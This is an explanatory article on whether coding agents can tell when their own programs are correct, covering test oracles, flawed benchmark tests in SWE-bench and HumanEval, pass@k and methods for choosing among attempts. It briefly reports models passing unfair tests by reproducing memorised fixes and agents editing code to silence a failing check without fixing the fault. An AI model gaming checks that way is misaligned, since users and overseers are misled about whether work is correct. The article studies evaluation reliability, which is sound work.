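# Can coding agents reliably tell when their own programs are correct?

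## What makes a program correct, and what decides it?

A coding agent is a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text, including source code) that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a programming task. A person gives it a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report or a description of a new function. The agent writes a program, usually runs some checks on it, and reports that the work is done. Often the only evidence that the program works is that report and a few tests the agent wrote itself. How good that evidence is depends on how one can tell whether a program's output is right, a problem that software testers faced long before language models existed.

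A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every input the specification allows. The specification is the statement of what the program should do, and it is usually informal and often incomplete. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, separate two relations that everyday talk about "working software" runs together. Write R for what people actually want, S for the written specification, W for the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run, and P for the program. Successful development then needs both

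$$S \wedge W \models R \quad \text{and} \quad P \models S,$$

that is, the specification (given the assumptions) delivers what people want, and the program satisfies the specification. One can fairly hold a coding agent to $P \models S$. Whether S captures R depends at least partly on whoever wrote the request.

### The input and the judgement

Testing a program means running it on some input and looking at the output. As Sion and April put it, a test therefore needs both an input and a judgement of whether the output is correct. A computer can easily generate millions of inputs, so the judgement is the hard part. Testers call whatever supplies it an oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978.

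Take a function that receives a list of meetings, each with a start and an end, and returns the number of rooms they need. The specification contains one rule that is easy to overlook: a meeting's end time is not part of the meeting. A meeting from 9 to 10 has left its room by 10, so a meeting from 10 to 11 can use the same one, and for these two meetings the right answer is 1. If meeting $i$ runs from $s_i$ to $e_i$, the answer in general is

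$$\text{rooms} = \max_t \; \#\{\, i : s_i \le t < e_i \,\},$$

the largest number of meetings under way at any moment $t$. Now suppose an agent writes the function with $t \le e_i$ where it should have $t < e_i$. At 10 o'clock the program counts both meetings and returns 2. The agent then writes a test for exactly this case, works out the expected output from the same reading of the rule, and puts down 2. The test passes. The program is wrong, the test is wrong too, and nothing in the green tick gives this away. The input was actually an excellent choice, since back-to-back meetings are where the two readings of the rule come apart. The oracle was the problem.

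*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups according to where the judgement comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which come from a formal statement of the intended behaviour. The formula above is one, since a computer could evaluate it for each test input and compare the result with the program's output. Assertions are conditions that a programmer writes into the code for the computer to check during a run. Each covers a single property, for instance that the number of rooms never exceeds the number of meetings. The survey traces assertions back to Alan Turing, who already wanted the tester to be someone other than the developer. One of the earliest systems, DAISTS, used equations, such as one stating that adding an item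 to a stack and then removing it leaves the original stack, unless the stack was already full. If the program violates the equation, one of the two is wrong, but the violation alone does not show which.

Derived oracles, with 245 publications, base the judgement on an existing source, such as a manual, records of earlier runs or a previous version of the program. If a team rewrites the meeting-room function to make it faster, the old version can supply the expected outputs for the new one. This works as long as the old version was right.

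Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs that nobody can test in the ordinary way because no oracle exists. People write many programs precisely because they don't know the answer. For such programs, Davis and Weyuker proposed a "pseudo-oracle", a second program written independently by another team or in another language. The tester compares the outputs of the two programs, a method now called differential testing. When the correct value of any single output is unknown, testers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks relations between several outputs.

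An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of what a program is for. A crash is nearly always a failure, so a meeting-room function that crashes on an empty list is faulty regardless of the rule about end times. Such checks take little effort and apply to almost any program, though Barr and colleagues point out that behaviour that is abnormal in one system can be normal in another. They also miss wrong answers from programs that otherwise run normally, such as a program that returns 2 when it should return 1.

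The remaining 56 publications concern what to do when the judgement can't be automated and a person has to look at the output. A person can judge the output for two meetings at a glance, but hardly anyone would try to do it for 400 meetings across a week. People also make mistakes. In an experiment by Staats and colleagues, which the survey cites, people misclassified half of the incorrect properties that a tool had inferred from Java programs.

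An agent's self-written test contains a definite expected output, as a specified oracle does, but the model derives that output from its own reading of a request in ordinary language. In effect, the model has taken the place of the human. If its reading is wrong, the code and the test can agree with each other and both depart from the specification, as happened with the two meetings.

### What a passing test leaves open

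Passing a set of tests does not prove a program correct, even if the oracle is perfect and every expected output is therefore right. The table shows, for five inputs, the right answer and the output of the faulty program that counts end times.

| Meetings | Right answer | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 9–10, 11–12 | 1 | 1 |
| 9–11, 10–12 | 2 | 2 |
| 9–12, 10–11, 13–14 | 2 | 2 |
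| 9–10, 10–11 | 1 | 2 |

The faulty program passes the first four rows, which look like a reasonable test suite because they cover the empty list, separate meetings, overlapping meetings and a meeting inside another. The last row is a counterexample, a legal input on which a program gives a wrong result. A tester who doesn't think of back-to-back meetings will miss it.

Testing every input is rarely practical. Even if meetings start and end on the hour within a single day, there are 300 possible meetings and so $300^5$, or about 2.4 trillion, different lists of five. The tester would also need to know the right answer for each list. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once, but it can only show that the program meets a formal specification, and most requests to coding agents are written in ordinary language.

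So the evidence from testing runs in one direction. Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1972 that a test can show a program to be wrong but can never show it to be right, and Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, works out a consequence that is easy to miss. The setting is automated program repair, where a technique proposes a patch (a set of edits to existing code) for each bug, and researchers compare techniques by how many of their patches are correct. Say techniques A and B face three bugs. On the first they propose the same patch, so it cannot separate them. On the second, A's patch has passed every test but nobody has reviewed it, while B's has failed. On the third it is the other way round. Let $a$ be 1 if A's unreviewed patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define $b$ likewise for B. The difference in their success rates is

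$$\frac{a - b}{3}.$$

More tests can only turn $a$ or $b$ into 0. If both become 0, the techniques tie. If only $b$ does, the difference is $a/3$, which might still be zero. Testing therefore cannot show that A is better. Someone has to establish that A's patch is correct, either by reviewing it or by showing that it is equivalent to a known good fix. Nafis spent 34.7 hours of machine time on three test campaigns that could not settle one such comparison, then settled it with a 0.8-hour re-run of the developers' own fix.

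A check on a program can err by passing a wrong program (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection). Barr and colleagues compare a real check, or oracle, $D$ with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle $G$ that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$ for every observed behaviour $a$, which means it never commits a false acceptance. It is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, which means it never commits a false rejection. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

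Their definitions apply to single behaviours, and judging whole programs is more complicated. A test suite can accept a wrong program because an expected output is wrong, or because all the expected outputs are right but no test uses an input that exposes the bug. A single bad test is enough to make the suite reject a correct program. For example, every correct meeting-room program fails a suite that contains the agent's test with the expected output of 2. Because a program has to pass all the tests, adding a test can only reduce false acceptances and only increase false rejections, if it changes either. Every attempt to build a better test suite faces this trade-off.

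### How far to trust hidden tests

Measuring how well an agent judges its own programs requires a correctness label for each program that does not come from the agent. Researchers nearly always use hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, and count a program as correct if it passes them all. Sion and April use this approach to define an "evaluation gap", the probability that a program passes the tests its builder could see minus the probability that it passes the hidden ones. But hidden tests also check only finitely many inputs against somebody's expected outputs, and they sometimes accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones.

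False acceptance drew attention first. HumanEval, for several years one of the most widely used collections of programming tasks for language models, has 164 small Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for adding more tests. EvalPlus used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem, made around a thousand more through small mutations (adding 1 to a number, removing an item from a list), and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. This raised the average to 764 tests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones.

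One of the incorrect programs that had passed the original tests was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then, in its last line, converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The elements still came out in the right order on the original test inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of the reference solutions that served as the oracle, covering 11% of the problems, and had to reimplement the whole set. One faulty solution, a function to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

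HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest, and studies of coding agents tend to use SWE-bench or a benchmark derived from it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how patches are labeled correct or incorrect. Each task starts from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the change that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

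Published counts of wrong patches that pass these tests vary a good deal. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect, and a manual review of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75% of the patches passed but were incorrect. *UTBoost* (2025) traced 79 false acceptances in SWE-bench Verified to the software that reads the test logs rather than to weak tests. In one case, the software had treated the message "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test.

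*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports the largest figure, with 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents (19.78%) failing stronger tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues used a language model to write tests for lines near the official fix that the existing tests never ran. They then had the model write subtly wrong variants of the fix, and added tests to catch the variants that still passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth.

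A fifth of all "solved" tasks is a large share, and there is reason to think it is an overestimate. The opening example in Yu and colleagues is an issue asking the web framework Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The official fix converts the password to a string first, while 25 agent patches do not. Those patches passed the original test because its only password, "secret", was already a string. The new test uses passwords that are not strings, and on these the patches do behave differently from the official fix. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords, and competent reviewers could disagree about whether the specification allows them.

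In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked how often this sort of doubt arises. Two of the three have an interest in the subject, because they work for a company whose product puts an AI reviewer between agents and the code base. They took 90 Django patches, 60 of them wrong by the stronger tests and 30 correct, and checked every label against a set of written rules. Language-model agents applied the rules first, and the researchers then reviewed the results. Eleven labels changed. Eight "wrong" patches turned out to be correct, seven because the failing test checked some detail of the official fix that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test itself was broken. Three "correct" patches turned out to be wrong, because the official fix handled an input that the patch did not, and no test included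 that input. That left 55 wrong patches. A language model then checked these and judged that, for 32 of them, the issue may not require what the failing test checks.

If only about a third of the original 60 rejections are beyond dispute, and the same holds for all 2,184, the 20% would fall to very roughly 7%. That is a guess from one project and a small sample, and it may well be close to the older figure of 7.8% by coincidence, since that study found its errors in a different way. Still, 7% to 20% seems a reasonable range for the share of passing SWE-bench Verified patches that are wrong, with much of the spread coming from disagreement about what the issues require.

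False rejection looks at least as common on the harder tasks. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details. For example, one task is to make a code-analysis tool take account of Python type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the description. In one case, the original change fixed three issues but the task described only one. OpenAI picked the 138 problems for being hard, so they are not a fair sample, but even if the other 362 were all flawless, about 16% of the benchmark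 would be affected.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the official fix from its training data, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it tried could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of that benchmark. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final judgement marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers marked 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes through, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

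Sometimes the tests are fair but the system that runs them is faulty. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, and when the fix lies entirely within the code the model replaced, such a copy must pass. Nafis used this fact to check an archive of repair attempts for Java bugs and found that it recorded 10.7% of the copies as failures. On the bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the rate was 33.5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for RepairLLaMA, so the error would also have distorted any comparison between the two models.

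A program can also pass hidden tests and still not be fit to use. When project maintainers review agents' patches that pass the tests, they reject many of them. Some of the rejected patches fail to fix the issue properly or break something else, so they are false acceptances as the term is used here. Others give the right outputs but are badly written.

These error rates limit the score that even a perfect judge of programs can get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 patches pass the hidden tests and 30 fail, but 7 of the 70 are actually wrong and 6 of the 30 are actually right. A judge that never made a mistake would disagree with the labels 13 times, so it would score 87% and appear to accept a fifth of the wrong patches. The labels can also affect a study's conclusions. When Shen and colleagues left out their 32 doubtful patches, neither of their two hypotheses about the accuracy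 of AI reviewers held for any of the three models they tested. They rechecked all 90 patches because rechecking only those where the judge and the tests disagreed could have changed the labels only in the judge's favour.

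## How often does a model pick a correct attempt when it has one?

A language model can produce a different program each time it attempts a task, because its text generation is partly random. Some attempts may be correct and others wrong, but the agent can submit only one. Choosing among them is a fairly clean test of whether the model recognises a correct program, because the hidden tests can show afterwards whether a better choice was available.

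### What pass@k measures

The usual measure of what a model can produce in several tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For k = 1 it is simply the success rate of a single attempt. Researchers could estimate pass@k by generating exactly k attempts per task and checking whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, instead generated a larger number n of attempts for each task (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and computed

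$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. Say a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 21 of them use only the 7 wrong attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives a value that is too low on average. With 3 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, this method gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or only 0.832. It amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same wrong attempt can come up twice, and the five draws then cover fewer than five different attempts.

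Averaging over tasks also matters, because a model's success rate varies so much between them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61% (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*), because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

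Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct. It measures perfect selection, as if someone used the hidden tests to pick the best attempt. (Many papers call this the "oracle" score, but "oracle" has a different meaning in software testing.) Nobody has those tests when an agent fixes a new bug. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem early. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% with perfect selection from 100. It solved 44.5% when they chose the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average.

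One can express such a result as a recovered share, the part of the possible gain that a selection method actually achieves:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{selection accuracy} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@}k - \text{pass@1}}.$$

Selection accuracy is the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt is correct. The recovered share is the fraction of the gap in selection accuracy between a random pick and perfect selection that a method closes. It is 0% on average for a random pick, 100% for perfect selection, and negative for a method that does worse than random. For Codex-S, it was 6.8/39.8, or 17%.

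Interest in repeated attempts grew a great deal after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how far pass@k can climb. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The 56% assumes that the hidden tests are used to choose the attempt. For mathematics problems, where they had no such tests, Brown and colleagues also tried practical ways to choose an answer. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% when the answer chosen was the most common one or the one a separately trained scoring model rated highest. Voting gains little because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts doesn't change which answer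 is most common.

Imperfect hidden tests can also inflate pass@k when k is very large. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but 1% of its wrong patches pass the tests. With 250 attempts, the chance that at least one patch passes and the task counts as solved is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same patch, so some patches could pass on a lucky run. Their results were similar without those problems, but removing them doesn't address tests that are consistently too weak. Tests can also reject correct solutions. In CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution on 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check.

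### Choosing among eight patches

The most detailed recent measurement for coding agents is in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified eight times, then chose among the stored patches without access to the hidden tests.

The model chose a patch in two steps. First, for each patch, it read the issue and the patch in five separate calls and answered yes or no to whether the patch resolved the issue without breaking anything. Patches that never received a yes were eliminated. The model then compared the remaining patches in pairs, in both orders, because language models sometimes favour whichever option they read first. A patch won a pair only if the model preferred it in both orders, and the patch with the most wins became the final answer. During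 this selection, the model ran no code and saw only the issue and the patches, not the rest of the repository.

A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0%. The chosen patch was correct on 76.4%, so the recovered share of that gap is 78%. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, and using the eight stored attempts' average of 68.4% instead lowers the recovered share to about 75%. The 76.4% is the best result from six settings for the yes/no step, but the others all scored at least 75.8%, so the choice of setting makes little difference.

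The pool contained a correct patch for 395 of the 500 tasks (79.0%), and the model picked a correct one for 382 of those 395 (97%). That 97% is only limited evidence of good judgement, because a random pick from the same pool would have been right on 87% of the 395 tasks. On many of them, most or all of the eight patches were correct. Of the 118 tasks the system failed, 105 (89%) had no correct patch in the pool. Eight more attempts per task would hardly have helped, because pass@16 was only 79.2%.

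The results are less impressive on other pools of attempts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated the pairwise step alone, with three votes per pair, on patches from four models. They also tried it on 258 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with five attempts at each. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B on SWE-bench Verified eight times, and selected patches by running tests that the different attempts had written. The table gives the success rates. Its last column covers only tasks where the pool held a correct attempt, and shows how often the chosen attempt was correct and how often a random pick would have been.

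| Pool | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selection | Recovered share | Correct when possible (random pick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% | 96% (87%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% | 91% (84%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% | 88% (70%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% | 82% (75%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, LiveCodeBench | 70.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 46% | 93% (87%) |
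| Kozuchi (Qwen3.5-27B) | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 51% | 92% (83%) |

The Kozuchi results show why the recovered share is more informative than the last column. All eight attempts were correct on 234 tasks and none was correct on 92, so the choice mattered only for the other 174. The selection method picked a correct patch on about 80% of those, against about 60% for a random pick. The 234 easy tasks inflate the last column but cancel out of the recovered share, because they add equally to all three of its terms.

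The recovered share depends on the baseline, however. In the Gemma pool, the first attempt happened to be correct on 61.8% of tasks, compared with an average of 56.0% across all eight attempts. Always submitting the first attempt would therefore have scored slightly higher than the judge's 61.0%. Choosing the shortest patch would have scored 62.8%, but the same rule scored only 29.4% on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool. On LiveCodeBench, filtering the attempts with each problem's example tests also reached 75.2%, so the model's judgement added nothing to a check that takes almost no compute.

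Selection using tests supplied with the task also falls short of perfect selection. In *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?*, Long, Hao and colleagues (2026) used four such tests to select among eight programs for each of 500 tasks. On CodeARC, where a model has to write a function from examples of its behaviour, the chosen program was correct on 27.0% of tasks, compared with 31.2% for perfect selection. On RunBugRun, a collection of buggy programs to repair, it was correct on 71.4%, compared with 75.4%. Long and colleagues don't report the average success rate of the eight programs, so one can't compute a recovered share. The two gaps are nearly the same size, but the one on CodeARC is more serious because selection failed on about one in seven of the tasks that had a correct program, compared with one in nineteen on RunBugRun.

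### Producing a correct attempt and recognising it

Sunkaraneni and colleagues explain these differences by arguing that a system needs both coverage, meaning it produces a correct attempt, and identifiability, meaning it has some information that distinguishes this attempt from the wrong ones. They prove that more attempts increase coverage but don't necessarily provide identifiability.

The proof uses an artificial case in which a model produces each of 100 possible programs equally often, and exactly one of them is wrong. A correct program turns up 99% of the time, so coverage is excellent. A judge must then pick the better of any two programs, say number 3 and number 8. To do better than chance in every case, it would have to prefer number 8 more than half the time when number 3 is wrong, and number 3 more than half the time when number 8 is wrong. But the attempts look exactly the same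 in both cases, however many there are, so a judge with nothing else to go on must behave the same way in both. No such judge can do better than chance in every case.

This applies to the worst case. Real attempts often carry some information about which program is correct, because correct programs tend to agree on most inputs while wrong ones can fail in different ways. Several selection rules use this, but they work only when the wrong programs make different mistakes. If most of a model's attempts at the meeting-room function count a meeting's end time as part of the meeting, agreement favours the wrong program.

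Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested the effect of better information more directly. They kept the same eight Qwen3.6-27B patches per task, so perfect selection stayed at 79.2%, and changed only what the judge, also Qwen3.6-27B, could see. When it saw only the issue and the patches, the judge preferred the correct patch in 56% of the comparisons in which it expressed a preference. With access to the repository, this rose to 63%. Selection accuracy rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, a gain of 13 tasks, and the reported recovered share rose from 24% to 40%. Those two shares imply that an average attempt succeeds 63.2% of the time, but the paper elsewhere gives 66.4% for the Qwen3.6-27B pool. With the higher figure, the shares would be 5% and 25%. The judge improved in either case, but how good it was without repository access is less certain.

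A judge that is right 56% or 63% of the time seems hardly worth consulting, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that repeated votes can turn a weak preference into a reliable one. Suppose that for every pair of one correct and one wrong attempt, the judge prefers the correct one with probability at least 1/2 + σ, where σ is some positive number. They call σ the judge's edge. If one takes the majority of r independent votes, the probability that it favours the wrong attempt is at most

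$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}.$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent votes is likely to stray from its expected value. With k attempts, there are fewer than k² pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, so the chance that the majority vote gets any of them wrong is at most k² times the bound for a single pair. If the majority gets every pair right, each correct attempt beats all the wrong ones. A wrong attempt can then beat only other wrong attempts, so it has fewer wins than any correct attempt, and the attempt with the most wins is correct. Yes/no checks reduce the error further by removing some wrong attempts before the comparisons start.

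If ties count as half a correct answer, the Qwen judge's edge is 0.04 without the repository and 0.09 with it. For eight attempts, the theorem guarantees an error below 5% after about 2,200 votes per pair without the repository and 440 with it. These numbers are large, but they are upper limits on the votes needed, and the error falls exponentially as votes accumulate.

The problem is that large gains from repeated voting depend on the votes being independent. If a judge were right 70% of the time on every pair and its votes were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of fifteen 95%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues varied the number of votes on the GPT-5.4 nano patches, using comparisons alone. Selection accuracy was 75.5% with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three or five, and 75.9% with fifteen, compared with 79.0% for perfect selection. The first two extra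 votes helped a little, and adding more didn't improve accuracy further.

Calls to the same model may well be independent in a narrow sense, since each uses fresh randomness. If so, the other part of the assumption, that the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, must be false. The measured edge is an average across pairs. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on six pairs out of ten and 10% of the time on the other four. Its average accuracy is 61%, but adding votes won't raise it. A majority of many votes will be right on the first six pairs and wrong on the other four, for an accuracy of about 60%. The votes on those four pairs will mostly repeat the same error, even though the calls are independent.

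Iyengar models this by giving each attempt its own probability of fooling the judge, and finds that extra votes can make accepted programs less likely to be correct. In an invented example, a judge accepts each correct program with probability 0.9. A third of the wrong programs are convincing, and the judge accepts each of these with probability 0.7. It accepts each of the other wrong programs with probability 0.05. If 30% of all programs are correct, 59% of those that pass a single vote are correct. After a very large number of votes, the majority accepts all the correct programs and all the convincing wrong ones but none of the others, and the share falls to 56%. In general, more votes lower this share whenever they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong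 answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

Using several different models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth only two independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. That experiment asked the judges whether one sentence follows from another, so the exact number may not carry over to code.

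### Sampling until a check accepts

Agents often use a simpler procedure than choosing from a fixed pool. They write a program, run a check, and try again if the program fails. This would work very well if the check never accepted a wrong program, because mistakenly rejecting a correct one would only lead to extra attempts. A check that sometimes accepts wrong programs limits how well the procedure can do.

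Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, f the check's false acceptance rate among wrong programs, and r, from here on, its false rejection rate among correct ones. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p(1 − r), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. In all other cases the check rejects it and the agent starts afresh. The agent stops at the first accepted program, so the probability that this program is correct is

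$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more of them doesn't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. For example, a check might accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones. On a task where 30% of attempts are correct, the accepted program is then correct 66% of the time. On a harder task where only 5% of attempts are correct, that falls to 19%.

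If the agent gives up after N attempts, the chance of ending with a correct accepted program rises with N towards this limit, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. The next table compares it with pass@N for the two tasks.

| Attempts allowed | p = 0.3: pass@N | p = 0.3: correct program accepted | p = 0.05: pass@N | p = 0.05: correct program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
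| 8 | 94% | 65% | 34% | 17% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% | 64% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% | 99% | 19% |

In terms of odds, the formula means that passing the check multiplies the odds that a program is correct by (1 − r)/f, which is 4.5 here. On the harder task, where the odds start at 1 to 19, the multiplier would have to be 361 for an accepted program to have a 95% chance of being correct. With the same false rejection rate, the check could accept only about one in every 400 wrong programs.

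Some real checks fall far short of this. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B give yes/no verdicts on SWE-bench patches, it accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an accepted patch is no more likely to be correct than one picked at random. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted 97% of correct programs and 56% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1.7.

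The formula describes one task. Across a mixture of tasks, more attempts can make results worse. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. The share of false acceptances increased with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was a fresh start and the check stayed the same. Models pass the tests early on easy problems, so a problem that remains after several rejections is probably hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem.

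They illustrate this with a mathematical model whose numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B. An attempt is correct with probability 0.87 on easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 0.13 on hard ones. The check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct with probability 84%. This falls to 58% for a program accepted on the second attempt and 42% for one accepted on the third. If shipping a wrong program does as much harm as shipping a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if computing time is free. In their experiments with two families of Llama models, it was best to stop after at most five attempts when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good. If the harm is great enough, it is best not to try at all.

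Weaker models also had higher false acceptance rates than stronger ones, so retrying cannot always make up for a weaker model. If 66% of a model's accepted programs are correct, more attempts will never make it as accurate as a model that is correct 70% of the time on its first attempt. In the experiment, even unlimited attempts would not have raised the weaker models to GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

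The size of the effect depends on the models, which are now old, and on HumanEval's thin tests, but the argument doesn't depend on either. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and assumed that these never rejected a correct program. An agent that relies on its own tests has a harder task, because those tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

Most coding agents also don't start over after a failed check. They read the error message and edit the program until the check passes. The attempts are then no longer independent, and f may change, because an edit can remove the symptom that the check detects without fixing the fault. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) addresses this case, in which a check that is reliable on single programs can wrongly accept more and more programs as the loop continues. It proposes a stopping rule that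 keeps the expected share of wrong programs among the accepted ones below a chosen level, though the rule can end with fewer accepted programs than the user asked for.

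## What rules can a model use to choose among its attempts?

An agent without access to the hidden tests can choose among its attempts using the probability the model assigned to each program's text, the programs' behavior when run, their results on tests the model wrote, or a model's review of the code. Researchers have based selection rules on each of these, and most of the rules treat some form of agreement as evidence of correctness.

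### From a program's text to its behaviour

The cheapest rule uses numbers the model has already computed. A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. The usual score for a program with L tokens is the average logarithm of these probabilities,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{task and earlier tokens}).$$

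Averaging the score over tokens keeps long programs from ranking lower merely because they have more tokens. Choosing the program with the highest score recovered 17% of the possible gain for Codex-S. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) uses the score only to break ties between programs that pass the available tests and to choose a program when none passes.

This rule can fail because it scores text, and the same function can be written in many ways. Suppose a model writes a correct meeting-room function in eight ways, each with probability 5%, and one wrong version with probability 20%. The correct behaviour is twice as likely as the wrong one (40% against 20%), but the most probable text is wrong.

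Grouping programs by behaviour fixes this. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for competitive programming, ran its programs on model-generated inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, and favoured the larger groups. This rule doesn't require expected outputs, which are the hardest part of writing a test. MBR-Exec (short for "minimum Bayes risk") picks the program whose outputs agree most, on average, with those of the others.

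Programs that give the same outputs on a few inputs may still differ on others. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for such differences with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and works out the conditions under which the program takes each path. A solver then searches for an input that makes two programs give different outputs. On one LiveCodeBench task, ten programs all passed the published examples, but the solver found that for the list [0, 0, −1] one returned 0 and another returned 1. The ten programs fell into four groups, and all seven in the largest group were correct. If the solver finds no difference between two programs within its time limit, the method treats them as equivalent.

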